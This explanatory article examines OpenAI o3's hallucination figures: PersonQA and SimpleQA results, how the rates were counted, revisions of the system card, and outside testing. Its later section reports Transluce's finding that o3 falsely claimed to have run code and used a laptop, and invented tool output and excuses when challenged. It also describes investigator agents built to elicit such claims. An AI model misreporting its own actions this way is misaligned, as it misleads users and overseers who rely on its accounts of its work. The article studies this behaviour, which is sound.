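# OpenAI o3's higher hallucination rate: what the system card disclosed and what public use added

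## OpenAI o3, its release and the document that came with it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model o3 on 16 April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. It also published a system card, a report on its safety tests of the two models. According to the card's short section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), o3's hallucination rate was 33% on a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1, the model it replaced. AI companies had steadily reduced such errors for more than two years, according to *Sources* (2025), a digest of press reports by IEEE ComSoc. Although o3 was a stronger model than o1, it made more of them.

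### What kind of model o3 is

A language model first learns to predict text, and in doing so learns many facts, some more reliably than others. A reasoning model is then trained further with reinforcement learning. It attempts a problem, writes out its working (the "chain of thought") and gives an answer. Training rewards the attempts that turn out well, which reinforces whatever habits earned the reward. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) describes the result as a model that thinks before it answers and learns to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. On the questions about people, o3 made more false statements than o1, although a reader could fairly expect a model trained this way to make fewer. OpenAI gives only a partial explanation, which is that o3 tends to make more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It added that understanding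 the cause would take more research.

Both o1 and o3 belong to this family, which OpenAI calls the o-series. o3 differs from o1 mainly in scale and tool use. OpenAI (2025) reported in its launch post that it had increased both the computation used for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering by another order of magnitude. It had also trained o3 to use tools while reasoning, so the model can search the web, run Python code or crop an image before it answers.

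When asked for a fact, o3 can recall it from training or look it up, and the two methods have different error rates. A hallucination figure for o3 therefore means little without knowing whether the model could search the web during the test ("browsing on") or had to rely on memory ("browsing off").

### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

Suppose a model is asked what year Ilse Maarten, a fictional former mayor of a small Dutch town, took office, and the true answer is 1994. The reply "1994" is correct, "1998" is a hallucination, and "I don't know" is an abstention. *Why language models hallucinate*, a research post OpenAI published in September 2025, sorts answers the same way, into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. The post's definition of hallucination also requires the model to state the falsehood confidently, but graders of short answers mostly record only whether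 the answer was right, wrong or missing.

If a model gets R of a test's N questions right, gets W wrong and abstains on the rest, we can calculate three measures. Accuracy is R/N. The hallucination rate per question is W/N. Accuracy on attempted answers is R/(R+W), which excludes abstentions. Two made-up models on a test of 100 questions show how much these measures can differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
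|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 54 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 54% |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 36% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 80% | 60% |

Model B has both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate because it answers nearly everything. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, Model A scores 40 − 10k and Model B scores 54 − 36k, so Model A is ahead when k is larger than about 0.54. Model B may suit someone who checks every answer anyway, but not someone who pastes the answers into a legal brief.

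The unit of counting can change a figure just as much. Some tests count questions, others count the separate claims inside a long answer, and others count whole responses that contain at least one error. A response with one false claim out of twenty has a 5% error rate by claims, but a test that counts responses marks the whole response as an error. Hallucinations also include false statements about the model's own actions, such as a statement that it ran code when it ran none.

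### From announcement to withdrawal

OpenAI announced o3 months before releasing it. Thompson (2024), a commentator who keeps reference pages on language models, dates the announcement to 20 December 2024. A smaller model, o3-mini, came first, and its system card is dated 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, an early version of o3, optimised for web browsing, powers a ChatGPT feature that runs multi-step internet searches. Some paying customers were therefore using a variant of o3 about seven weeks before the model's release in April. However, that variant worked from web pages, so its record is a poor guide to how o3 performs from memory.

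On 16 April OpenAI added o3 and o4-mini to the model menu for ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and removed o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high, as MacRumors reported that day in *OpenAI Releases Smarter AI Models* (2025). Enterprise and education customers were to follow a week later. Free users could try o4-mini but not o3. Because the old models left as the new ones arrived, most subscribers could not put the same question to o1 and o3 and compare the answers. Only Pro users kept a version of the older model, o1-pro, for the time being. Developers could still use o1 through the API, which lets outside software call OpenAI's models. OpenAI's list of models due for retirement, *Deprecations*, gives 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for o1, so anyone with an API account could test o1 against o3 for a year and a half.

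A slower and more thorough version, o3-pro, followed on 10 June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. The GPT-5 system card names gpt-5-thinking, the new system's reasoning model, as the successor to o3, and OpenAI reported far fewer hallucinations for it. o3 was therefore OpenAI's main reasoning model for a little under four months.

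o3 stayed in service much longer than that. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paid users could still reach it through their settings on 28 May 2026, when the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI notified developers that it would shut down o3 in the API on 11 December 2026. Until then, the model's API status is "deprecated", which in OpenAI's usage means that it has a retirement date and works until that date. An undated label above the o3 card on OpenAI's safety site reads "no longer in production", which is too sweeping because developers can call the model until December.

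### What a system card is

OpenAI writes the system card and publishes it alongside the model. The landing page for the o3 card lists OpenAI as the only author (OpenAI, 2025). The company gave several outside groups early access, and the card has a section on their work. But the account of the research nonprofit METR's findings, for example, is explicitly labeled as OpenAI's summary and links to METR's own report.

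Most of the card concerns safety topics other than factual reliability. Hallucinations are one of nine topics in the chapter on observed safety challenges. The others include refusals of harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into complying with such requests, and social bias. A long separate chapter reports tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs these tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when such capabilities call for safeguards before release.

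The developer chooses what a system card includes and in how much detail. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI companies on openness, gives OpenAI a score of zero on how it acquired its training data, citing a passage from the o3 card that names three broad kinds of source without further detail. The card is similarly brief about the hallucination tests. It describes PersonQA, OpenAI's test about people, in a single sentence, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote a few days after the release that he could find no further details of it anywhere (Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*).

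OpenAI published a system card when it launched o3, but it does not publish a separate card for every model. When it released GPT-4.1 in the API, also in April 2025, it shared the test results in a blog post. For o3-pro, it referred readers to the existing o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same.

The o3 system card carries conflicting dates, which can mislead anyone who cites it. The PDF and the landing page are both dated 16 April 2025, but the copy on OpenAI's safety site is marked "Published March 1, 2024". The 2024 date cannot be right, because the card compares o3 with o1, and the o1 version that OpenAI lists in its API dates from December 2024. A reader who trusted the safety site would conclude that OpenAI had withheld the result for more than a year, so the PDF's date is the one to use.

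OpenAI has also changed the text since release without changing the date on the PDF. When Willison copied out the hallucination section on 21 April 2025, it covered only PersonQA. The PDF now also has results for SimpleQA, a public test of about four thousand short factual questions. The blogger alby13, in *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests* (2025), still described only PersonQA on 23 April. The SimpleQA figures were public by 5 May, the date that New Savanna's *Hallucinations on the rise among more powerful AIs* (2025) gives for a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz and Karen Weise. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* quotes the newspaper's SimpleQA numbers, which match the card's. OpenAI probably revised the card between 23 April and 5 May, although the reporters may have got the numbers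 from the company another way. On 24 April 2026, OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's chain of thought to the safety-site copy. The card therefore contained less on release day than it does now, and its only hallucination result was the one for PersonQA.

### Measurement, publication, coverage

Accounts of the episode tend to run three events together: OpenAI measured the hallucination rate, OpenAI published it, and the press reported it.

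OpenAI measured o3's hallucination rate before releasing the model, since the result appears in the system card published with it. OpenAI gives no date for the PersonQA run. It does say that it tested for dangerous capabilities throughout training, on intermediate versions of the models, and in a final automated sweep on the versions it was about to launch. If the hallucination tests followed the same schedule, somebody at OpenAI could have seen a first warning weeks before release. OpenAI could also have run them only in the final sweep, in which case the result may have been a few days old at release. The card is consistent with both schedules, and the difference affects how much time the company had to act.

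OpenAI published the system card on Wednesday 16 April and linked to it from the launch post. The company disclosed the hallucination result itself, in a table with columns for o3, o4-mini and o1 below a short description of the test.

Press coverage began two days later. NDTV's *OpenAI's Reasoning Models Are "Hallucinating" And Creators Have No Idea Why* (2025), from 19 April, credits the technology site TechCrunch with the story. The OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental body's AI incident monitor, lists later coverage as well. Its earliest article on the hallucination rates is from 18 April, in the Spanish-language DiarioBitcoin, and most are from 20 and 21 April, in Korean, Chinese, Spanish and English. By then Willison was counting "dozens of headlines" and wondering whether the number justified them.

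The hallucination rates reported around the world that week, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, all come from one table in OpenAI's system card. An entry in the OECD monitor shows how easily this gets lost. The monitor sorts articles into hazards, where harm could follow, and incidents, where harm has happened, and attaches short justifications that the OECD does not endorse as its own view. It classified one Korean article on the doubled rate as an incident, with harm already "realized", because the hallucination rates "have been measured". This treated a score on an internal test as harm to users, although the article mentioned no users.

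OpenAI had the hallucination figure before it released o3, and the public could read it from the first day. One remaining question is whether either fact affected what OpenAI released and when, or what people who opened ChatGPT that week expected of the new model. Another is whether later reports from users, journalists, outside testers or OpenAI itself added new observations or mostly repeated the system card's table.

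## OpenAI's own question-and-answer tests

The 33% figure appears in the hallucination table of the current o3 system card. OpenAI ran three models on two tests, PersonQA and SimpleQA, and reported each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on each test.

| Accuracy / hallucination rate | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 59% / 33% | 36% / 48% | 47% / 16% |
| SimpleQA | 49% / 51% | 20% / 79% | 47% / 44% |

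On both tests, o3 had the highest accuracy of the three models but also a higher hallucination rate than o1. o4-mini did worse than o1 on every measure. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world, but size does not explain o3's result.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI made SimpleQA public in 2024, and anyone can run it. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting the answer. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

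The team also made the questions hard on purpose. Annotators checked four answers to each question they wrote, all from OpenAI models and mostly from versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one answer was wrong. Because of this selection, o3's 51% error rate on SimpleQA is weak evidence of how often it errs on the questions people usually ask.

A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, if a model is asked which Dutch player scored against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and it names the wrong footballer but adds that it is not totally sure, the answer is still marked incorrect. "Hallucination" on SimpleQA thus includes errors that the model flagged as doubtful. OpenAI's later definition would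 exclude these errors because it requires confidence.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They also had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and investigated the answers that didn't match. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other, so even a model with perfect knowledge would sometimes appear to hallucinate. These faults matter little when comparing o3 with o1, because both models face the same questions.

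OpenAI describes PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, meant to elicit hallucinations. It has not published the questions, their number, the names of the people or how it chose them. It also has not said whether it filtered the questions for difficulty, as it did for SimpleQA, or how the grader treats a hedged answer. The *New York Times* article that IEEE ComSoc reproduces calls the people "public figures", but OpenAI's own description does not.

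The widely reported doubling of the hallucination rate comes only from PersonQA, which nobody outside OpenAI can rerun. On SimpleQA, which outsiders can check, the rate rose from 44% to 51%.

Both tests consist of isolated factual questions, unlike ordinary conversation. OpenAI had run a test closer to normal use for the o1 family. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) describes giving about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts to o1-preview, an early version of o1, while a second model read its chains of thought and answers. The second model flagged 0.04% of the responses as "intentional hallucinations", in which the chain of thought showed some awareness that the information was made up. Most were invented references to articles, books or websites. This figure is not comparable with o1's 16% on PersonQA because it excludes errors the model made unknowingly. The hallucination section of the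 o3 card has no test of this kind.

### A third of what?

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", so the 33% could be a share of all the questions or of those o3 tried to answer. OpenAI also writes that both tests measure accuracy on attempted answers. If accuracy and hallucination rate were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, since every attempt is either right or wrong. But o1's figures on PersonQA add up to 63%. Accuracy must therefore be a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate could still be a share of either.

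If the 33% hallucination rate is also a share of all questions, o3 gave 59 right and 33 wrong answers per 100 PersonQA questions, so it attempted 92 and got 64% of those right. If 33% is instead a share of attempts, 67% of o3's attempts were right. Since those right answers make up 59% of all questions, o3 attempted 59/0.67, or 88%, of the questions. The same two calculations for o1 and for SimpleQA give the following.

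| | Questions attempted: o3 | Questions attempted: o1 | Accuracy on attempted answers: o3 | Accuracy on attempted answers: o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, rate as share of all questions | 92% | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| PersonQA, rate as share of attempts | 88% | 56% | 67% | 84% |
| SimpleQA, rate as share of all questions | 100% | 91% | 49% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, rate as share of attempts | 100% | 84% | 49% | 56% |

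However OpenAI counted, o3 answered more often than o1, and its answers were less reliable. Both differences were large on PersonQA.

OpenAI probably calculated the hallucination rate as a share of all questions, not just those the model attempted. The o1 system card lists an accuracy of 7% and a hallucination rate of 60% on SimpleQA for an older model, o1-mini. If the 60% were a share of attempts, o1-mini would have attempted only about 18% of the questions. But Wei and colleagues found that it made no attempt at 28.5% of all questions, got 8.1% right and got 63.4% wrong, which is close to the card's 60%.

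OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) counts the same way. It breaks down o4-mini's SimpleQA results into 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions, and equates the share of wrong answers with the hallucination rate. Tom's Guide also treated the 33% as a share of questions in *OpenAI's leading models keep making things up*.

There is no published breakdown of the PersonQA results to confirm how OpenAI counted. OpenAI used the same two measures and definitions for both tests, so it is reasonable to assume that it counted the same way. The calculations below treat both rates as shares of all questions unless otherwise noted.

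### Whether "more claims" explains the errors

The figures support OpenAI's statement that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI's statement does not mention that wrong answers increased more than right ones.

Only some of o3's 17 extra errors come from answering more often. o1 was wrong on about a quarter of its attempts. At that rate, o3 would have given about 23 wrong answers in its 92 attempts, 7 more than o1. The other 10 come from o3's lower accuracy on the questions it attempted.

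A good objection to this calculation is that o1 presumably abstained on the questions it was least likely to get right, so a model that also answers those should have a lower success rate. Perhaps o3 performed exactly like o1 on the 63 questions o1 answered, then answered 29 that o1 had declined, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. In that case, the only change would be that o3 answers more often.

The same totals of 59 right and 33 wrong would also result if o3 answered incorrectly 10 questions that o1 had right, and answered 22 of the 29 additional questions correctly. In that case, o3 would have lost facts that o1 could recall while gaining others, which is a different fault and would need a different remedy. Only results for each question could show which happened, and OpenAI has published only the totals.

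Results for OpenAI's other models also suggest that making more claims does not fully explain o3's higher hallucination rate. OpenAI reported PersonQA scores in several system cards before o3's. The table below lists some of those scores, with the number of attempts calculated as before.

| Model and system card | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted answers |
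|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (o1 card, December 2024) | 50% | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| o3-mini (o3-mini card, January 2025) | 22% | 15% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 (GPT-4.5 card, February 2025) | 78% | 19% | 97% | 80% |
| o1 (o3 card, April 2025) | 47% | 16% | 63% | 75% |
| o3 (o3 card, April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 92% | 64% |

GPT-4.5 did not have o3's kind of reasoning training. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) calls it the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". It attempted even more of the PersonQA questions than o3 did and got only 19% wrong. A model can therefore answer nearly everything without a high hallucination rate, provided that it has the facts. o3 made its errors because it answered nearly everything and had less factual knowledge to draw on.

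o3-mini went the other way. It had a lower hallucination rate than any of the others in the table, but it managed this by attempting little more than a third of the questions, and its attempts were less reliable than o3's. A low hallucination rate on PersonQA can mean that a model knows a lot about people or that it seldom answers questions about them.

o3 got more questions right than GPT-4o, with about the same accuracy on the questions it attempted and a slightly higher hallucination rate, so it does not look like a step back from that model. It looked so much worse than o1 partly because o1 abstained so often.

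OpenAI adds that the effect "appears minor" on SimpleQA. For every 100 questions there, o3 attempted 9 more than o1, getting 2 more right and 7 more wrong. The effect is small because o1 had abstained on only about 9% of the questions, so o3 could not have attempted many more. o3 was at least as ready to answer on SimpleQA as on PersonQA, since it attempted every SimpleQA question, to within rounding, but declined 8% of those on PersonQA.

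Wei and colleagues write that an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those on which it is not confident. By that standard, o1's abstentions had some value. In the system card, OpenAI left open why o3 abstained less than o1, which is a question for research on training.

### When the extra answers are worth having

The scoring used earlier for Models A and B, in which a wrong answer loses *k* points, also works for o3 and o1. o3's lead over o1 per 100 PersonQA questions is

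(59 − 33*k*) − (47 − 16*k*) = 12 − 17*k*.

o3 comes out ahead only if *k* is below 12/17, or about 0.71. On SimpleQA its lead is 2 − 7*k*, so *k* has to be below about 0.29. If the hallucination rate is a share of attempts after all, the limits are lower still, at about 0.60 and 0.14.

The 0.71 limit is demanding because o3 comes out ahead on PersonQA only if a wrong answer does less than 0.71 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a researcher is trying to identify a person from a few hints and a false lead takes a minute to rule out, 12 more right answers may well be worth 17 more wrong ones. They are probably not worth it to someone writing a biographical note, where one invented date or job can undo the value of several correct ones. If right and wrong answers count equally, o1 scores higher than o3 on both tests, by 31 points to 26 on PersonQA and 3 to minus 2 on SimpleQA.

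Wei and colleagues propose the same kind of score and give a penalty of 9 as an example, which means a model needs to be right on at least 90% of its attempts to score above zero. None of the models they tested on SimpleQA in 2024 managed that, and neither o1 nor o3 comes close on either test. Neither model is suitable as a source of facts from memory for work that needs this level of reliability.

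o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on both tests, so o1 scores higher with any penalty for wrong answers, or with none. A developer might still choose o4-mini for its speed or price.

### How steady the figures are

OpenAI gives no error bars in the hallucination table, and it describes how it calculates 95% confidence intervals only for the card's dangerous-capability tests. The sampling error for SimpleQA can still be estimated, because the number of questions is public. With 4,326 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, and the difference between two models by about 2 points if their results are independent. The rise in the hallucination rate from 44% to 51% is well outside that range. The gain in accuracy from 47% to 49% is only about as large as the uncertainty, so o3 may not have been more accurate than o1 on SimpleQA.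 If so, the break-even penalty of 0.29 for a wrong answer is too generous to o3.

The same estimate is impossible for PersonQA without the number of questions, but one can calculate how many it would take for each difference to stand out from sampling error. The 12-point gain in accuracy would need about 130 questions and the 17-point gap in hallucination rate only about 50, so the higher hallucination rate could be luck only if the test were very small.

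The o1 results that OpenAI used for comparison are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the o1 card of December 2024, OpenAI reported 55% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate for o1 on PersonQA. The GPT-4.5 card of February 2025 repeats both numbers. The o3-mini card, published between the two, has PersonQA results for o1-mini but not for o1. The o3 card lists o1's accuracy as 47% and its hallucination rate as 16%.

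OpenAI notes in the o3 card that scores for models already in service come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. But o1's accuracy fell by eight points, which is more than a slight change. The newer scores imply that o1 attempted 63% of the questions rather than 75%, while the share of attempted answers that were correct barely changed, from 73% to 75%. Either an update made o1 more likely to abstain or OpenAI changed something in the test, and the published figures are compatible with both.

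o3's hallucination rate of 33% is about two thirds higher than the 20% in o1's December scores, so the headlines' "twice as often" depends on which version of o1 is used for comparison. The December scores are worse for o3 in another respect. Against them, o3 gives only 4 more right answers per 100 questions and 13 more wrong ones, which lowers the break-even penalty for a wrong answer from 0.71 to 0.31. Compared with either version of o1, o3 answers more questions and gets more wrong.

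On SimpleQA, o1's scores are 47% and 44% in both the o1 card and the o3 card. OpenAI may have rerun the test and got the same numbers, but because o1's PersonQA scores changed so much between the two cards, it seems more likely that the company reused the December result. If so, the SimpleQA and PersonQA rows of the o3 table would refer to different versions of o1.

The cards also contain at least one probable error. The GPT-4.5 card gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52% on PersonQA. The o1 card lists those scores for GPT-4o-mini and gives GPT-4o 50% and 30%. The o3-mini card also has nearly identical scores for GPT-4o-mini, so someone seems to have copied the wrong column. OpenAI may have since corrected the entry, because soundtech2's April 2025 article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* puts GPT-4o's hallucination rate at 30%,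 apparently citing the GPT-4.5 card. Anyone who relied on the 52% figure would have concluded that o3 hallucinated far less than GPT-4o, when their rates were within a few points of each other.

### What was public on release day

The hallucination table originally had only the six PersonQA numbers. Willison (2025) and BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why* quote the original passage, and Tom's Guide quotes its last sentences. All three include OpenAI's closing call for research into "the cause of this result". The current version ends with "these results" instead, and adds a sentence before the call for research that compares the effect on SimpleQA with the larger one on PersonQA. The PersonQA numbers and the remark about o3 making more claims have not changed.

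OpenAI probably made the change in late April or early May. It had revised the card by 2 June, when Puneet Anand cited it for o3's SimpleQA scores in an article on the website of the software vendor AIMon. He dates the card 16 April, as the PDF does, so a reader of his table would assume OpenAI published the SimpleQA scores at launch. On its safety site, OpenAI notes that it added the chain-of-thought section in April 2026 but has no such note for SimpleQA.

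OpenAI may have added SimpleQA to the card while preparing its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a website it opened on 14 May 2025. The hub has the same two hallucination tests as the revised card, with the same two measures. It shows results for many of OpenAI's models side by side in four categories, one of which is hallucinations. OpenAI promised to update the hub from time to time, whereas system cards describe a model at launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company presented the hub as part of an effort to communicate more proactively about safety.

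The dates and the wording give this theory only weak support. The *New York Times* published the SimpleQA rates nine days before the hub opened, so the hub was not the first place they appeared. The revised card also describes the two tests in almost the same words as the o1 card, which reported both in December 2024. OpenAI then left SimpleQA out of the o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards, and out of the first version of the o3 card. The revision returned to reporting both tests, which OpenAI could have done with or without the hub in mind.

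OpenAI seems unlikely to have initially omitted the SimpleQA results to make o3 look better, because the PersonQA result it published on the first day was more damaging. o3's hallucination rate was higher on SimpleQA, at 51%, but the gap with o1 was much smaller. With PersonQA alone, however, early readers could not tell whether the problem went beyond questions about people. The SimpleQA results showed that it did, to a lesser degree.

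Scores on the hub also change. eWeek reported that the highest PersonQA accuracy of any model on the site was 70%. GPT-4.5 had scored 78% in its own system card less than three months earlier, and Engadget lists it among the models on the hub. Either OpenAI left GPT-4.5 out of the PersonQA chart or its score had dropped by at least eight points, as much as o1's did. OpenAI has changed the tests too. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a set of personal notes by xinli95, describes a later version of the site that uses a cleaned-up variant of SimpleQA. A hub score is therefore comparable with a system card score only if both come from the same version of the test and of the model.

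In the o3 card's hallucination section, OpenAI does not mention whether the models could browse the web during the tests. On the hub, it explains that the SimpleQA and PersonQA results represent a model's "base performance without the ability to browse the web", and that it expects browsing would improve some of them. It also says that its system cards include these evaluations, so the card's figures are almost certainly results with browsing off. o3's later SimpleQA score with browsing disabled, 54% right and 46% wrong in the listing on Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, is close enough to the card's 49% and 51% to be consistent with this. Neither test measures how often o3 errs when it looks an answer up, as it can in ChatGPT.

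## What outside testers found before release

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, had early access to a checkpoint of o3 (a saved version of a model in development) labelled o3-2025-04-03. It published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) on 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3. The study's main finding is that o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done, and defended those claims when users questioned them. PersonQA and SimpleQA don't measure this kind of falsehood because they ask for facts about the world, not about the model's own work.

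### The prime-number conversation

Transluce's human testers were the first to notice the behaviour. They were using o3 without a coding tool, so it could write code but not run it, yet it told them it had run code.

In the study's main example, a user asks for a random prime number. o3 supplies one and, when challenged, claims there is overwhelming statistical evidence that it is prime. That would be a reasonable answer from someone who had tested the number, because programs usually check very large numbers with a series of quick tests that a non-prime is likely to fail, and a number that passes them all is almost certainly prime. When the user presses further, o3 says it checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and shows the output. o3 had not run any program and had made up the output, including its performance figures.

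The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits, and a working primality test would have rejected it. When the user pointed out the problem, o3 still did not admit that it had never run any code. It first blamed a typing mistake. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and could not recover it because it had already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

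The wrong number is unsurprising, since large primes are hard to find without computing. The invented test is more serious because it gave the user a reason not to check. Someone who needed a prime for an encryption key might have accepted the SymPy output as proof.

### How Transluce tested for it

A few conversations can show that a behaviour exists but give little evidence of how easily it comes up, so Transluce automated the search with "investigator agents" built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent posed as a user and tried to get the model under test to claim it had done something it could not have done.

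Transluce ran the agents both with and without examples of the behaviour to work from. It collected 400 conversations per model without examples and 500 per model with them, or 2,000 for o3. A grader then scored each conversation for severity from 1 to 5, and Transluce counted those that scored 4 or more. It therefore counted whole conversations, whereas OpenAI's tests used single questions.

o3 was not the only model to behave this way. Transluce found the same kind of false claim in o1 and o3-mini, and OpenAI's o-series models falsely claimed to have used a coding tool more often than its GPT models did. The habit was therefore present in the model that o3 replaced, whose users had been exposed to it for months.

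In 71 transcripts, o3 falsely claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. TechSpot cites one in which it specified a 2021 MacBook Pro. If all 71 came from the 2,400 automated conversations with o3, about 3% of those conversations contained this claim. This is only one kind of fabricated action, so the percentage doesn't measure how often o3 fabricated actions overall.

Sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way with 400 conversations, and about 2 points with 2,000. How Transluce set up the conversations matters much more for interpreting the rates.

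### What the rates can and cannot support

Transluce tested the models with coding tools switched off. In ChatGPT, o3 can run Python, so it could answer a request for a prime number by generating and testing one. The study covers cases where a user expects the model to have a tool it lacks. This can happen in software built on the API, where the developer chooses which tools to connect, or in ChatGPT when a task requires something o3 cannot do there, such as using a laptop of its own.

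The investigator agents were also trying to elicit false claims. Most people who ask for help with a calculation do not spend several turns pressing the model to describe the computer it used. The rate from these conversations shows how readily a model makes false claims under that pressure, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Transluce warns against reading the differences between models as general differences in truthfulness. The study therefore cannot serve as a second measurement of the gap between o3 and o1 on PersonQA.

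Later research on other models shows that the test setup can strongly affect such rates. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that the rate at which 13 models fabricated tool use in failed runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Much of this came from the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written a request for the tool and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result.

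A different interface can change a model's behaviour considerably. In the same study, Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. The study therefore reports its fabrication rates as properties of the models in this harness. Transluce's rates need the same caution because they describe particular models talking to a particular kind of investigator, with no coding tool available.

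Because of these limits, the study is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have met this behaviour, but it is still good evidence that o3 could fabricate actions and keep up the story when questioned. o3 had no interpreter to close, so its statement about closing one was false even if the questions were leading.

### Wrong facts and fabricated actions

A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world, while a fabricated action is a false statement about what the model itself has done. If o3 gives the wrong year for a mayor's election, the right year may have appeared too rarely in training for it to recall, or it may have confused the mayor with someone else. Neither explanation fits its claim to have run a SymPy test, because no test took place.

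A model can discuss code honestly without running it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) counts a response as fabrication only if it presents the code as having already been run. Hedged statements about the output to expect, plans for what the model would do if it had a tool, and calculations by hand all count as honest. A word search flagged 26 responses from various models. Ten met the criterion for fabrication, and two domain experts who read them in full confirmed all ten. The word search could miss cases phrased in other ways, so the study, like Transluce's, shows that the behaviour occurs but doesn't estimate how common it is.

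The two kinds of falsehood also cause different problems for users. A user can check a date in a reference work, but checking a model's claim to have run a program is harder because it requires a record of what the model did. Often the only practical option is to repeat the work, which defeats the purpose of asking. The claim can also make a wrong answer more convincing, since people reasonably trust a tested result more than a guess.

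A model can also give the right answer while claiming an action it never took. Suppose a model without a search tool is asked what year Ilse Maarten, the fictional mayor from the earlier example, took office. The correct answer is 1994. The table applies SimpleQA's grading rules to five possible replies.

| Reply | Grade | Fabricated action? |
|---|---|---|
| "1994" | Correct | No |
| "1998" | Incorrect | No |
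| "1994. I checked the town archive." | Correct | Yes |
| "1998. I checked the town archive." | Incorrect | Yes |
| "I don't know. I checked the town archive and found nothing." | Not attempted | Yes |

The grade depends only on the year, so a model could add an invented archive visit to every reply without changing its score. Even an abstention can contain a fabricated action. A model could therefore score perfectly on SimpleQA and still mislead users about how it got its answers.

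PersonQA very probably does not count a false claim to have run code as a hallucination either, because the claim is not about any of the people in the test, although OpenAI has not published its grading instructions. The questions also give a model little reason to make such a claim, whereas a request for a large prime number gives it an obvious one. The 33% hallucination rate therefore does not include the behaviour that Transluce found, and a model that improved on PersonQA would not necessarily fabricate fewer actions.

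*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that many benchmarks that claim to measure honesty instead measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. When the MASK team measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. MASK tests only whether models lie under pressure, and a model may fabricate an action or invent a laptop without intending to deceive. Still, the result supports treating dishonesty and inaccuracy separately, as OpenAI did when it later tested its models for deception as well as factual errors.

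OpenAI had drawn a similar distinction when it counted "intentional hallucinations" in o1-preview, where the model showed some awareness that it was making things up. Transluce's category depends instead on whether the model took the action it claimed. A tester can often check this without knowing the model's reasoning, because a model with no coding tool cannot have run code.

### The outside testers in the system card

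In the o3 system card's section on third-party assessments, OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs and the government AI institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom. The card does not mention Transluce. OpenAI gave outside assessors access to test for risks from autonomous capabilities, deception and cybersecurity, and the two government institutes also looked at biological capabilities. The section includes no outside test of factual accuracy, so the card's only results on that are OpenAI's own.

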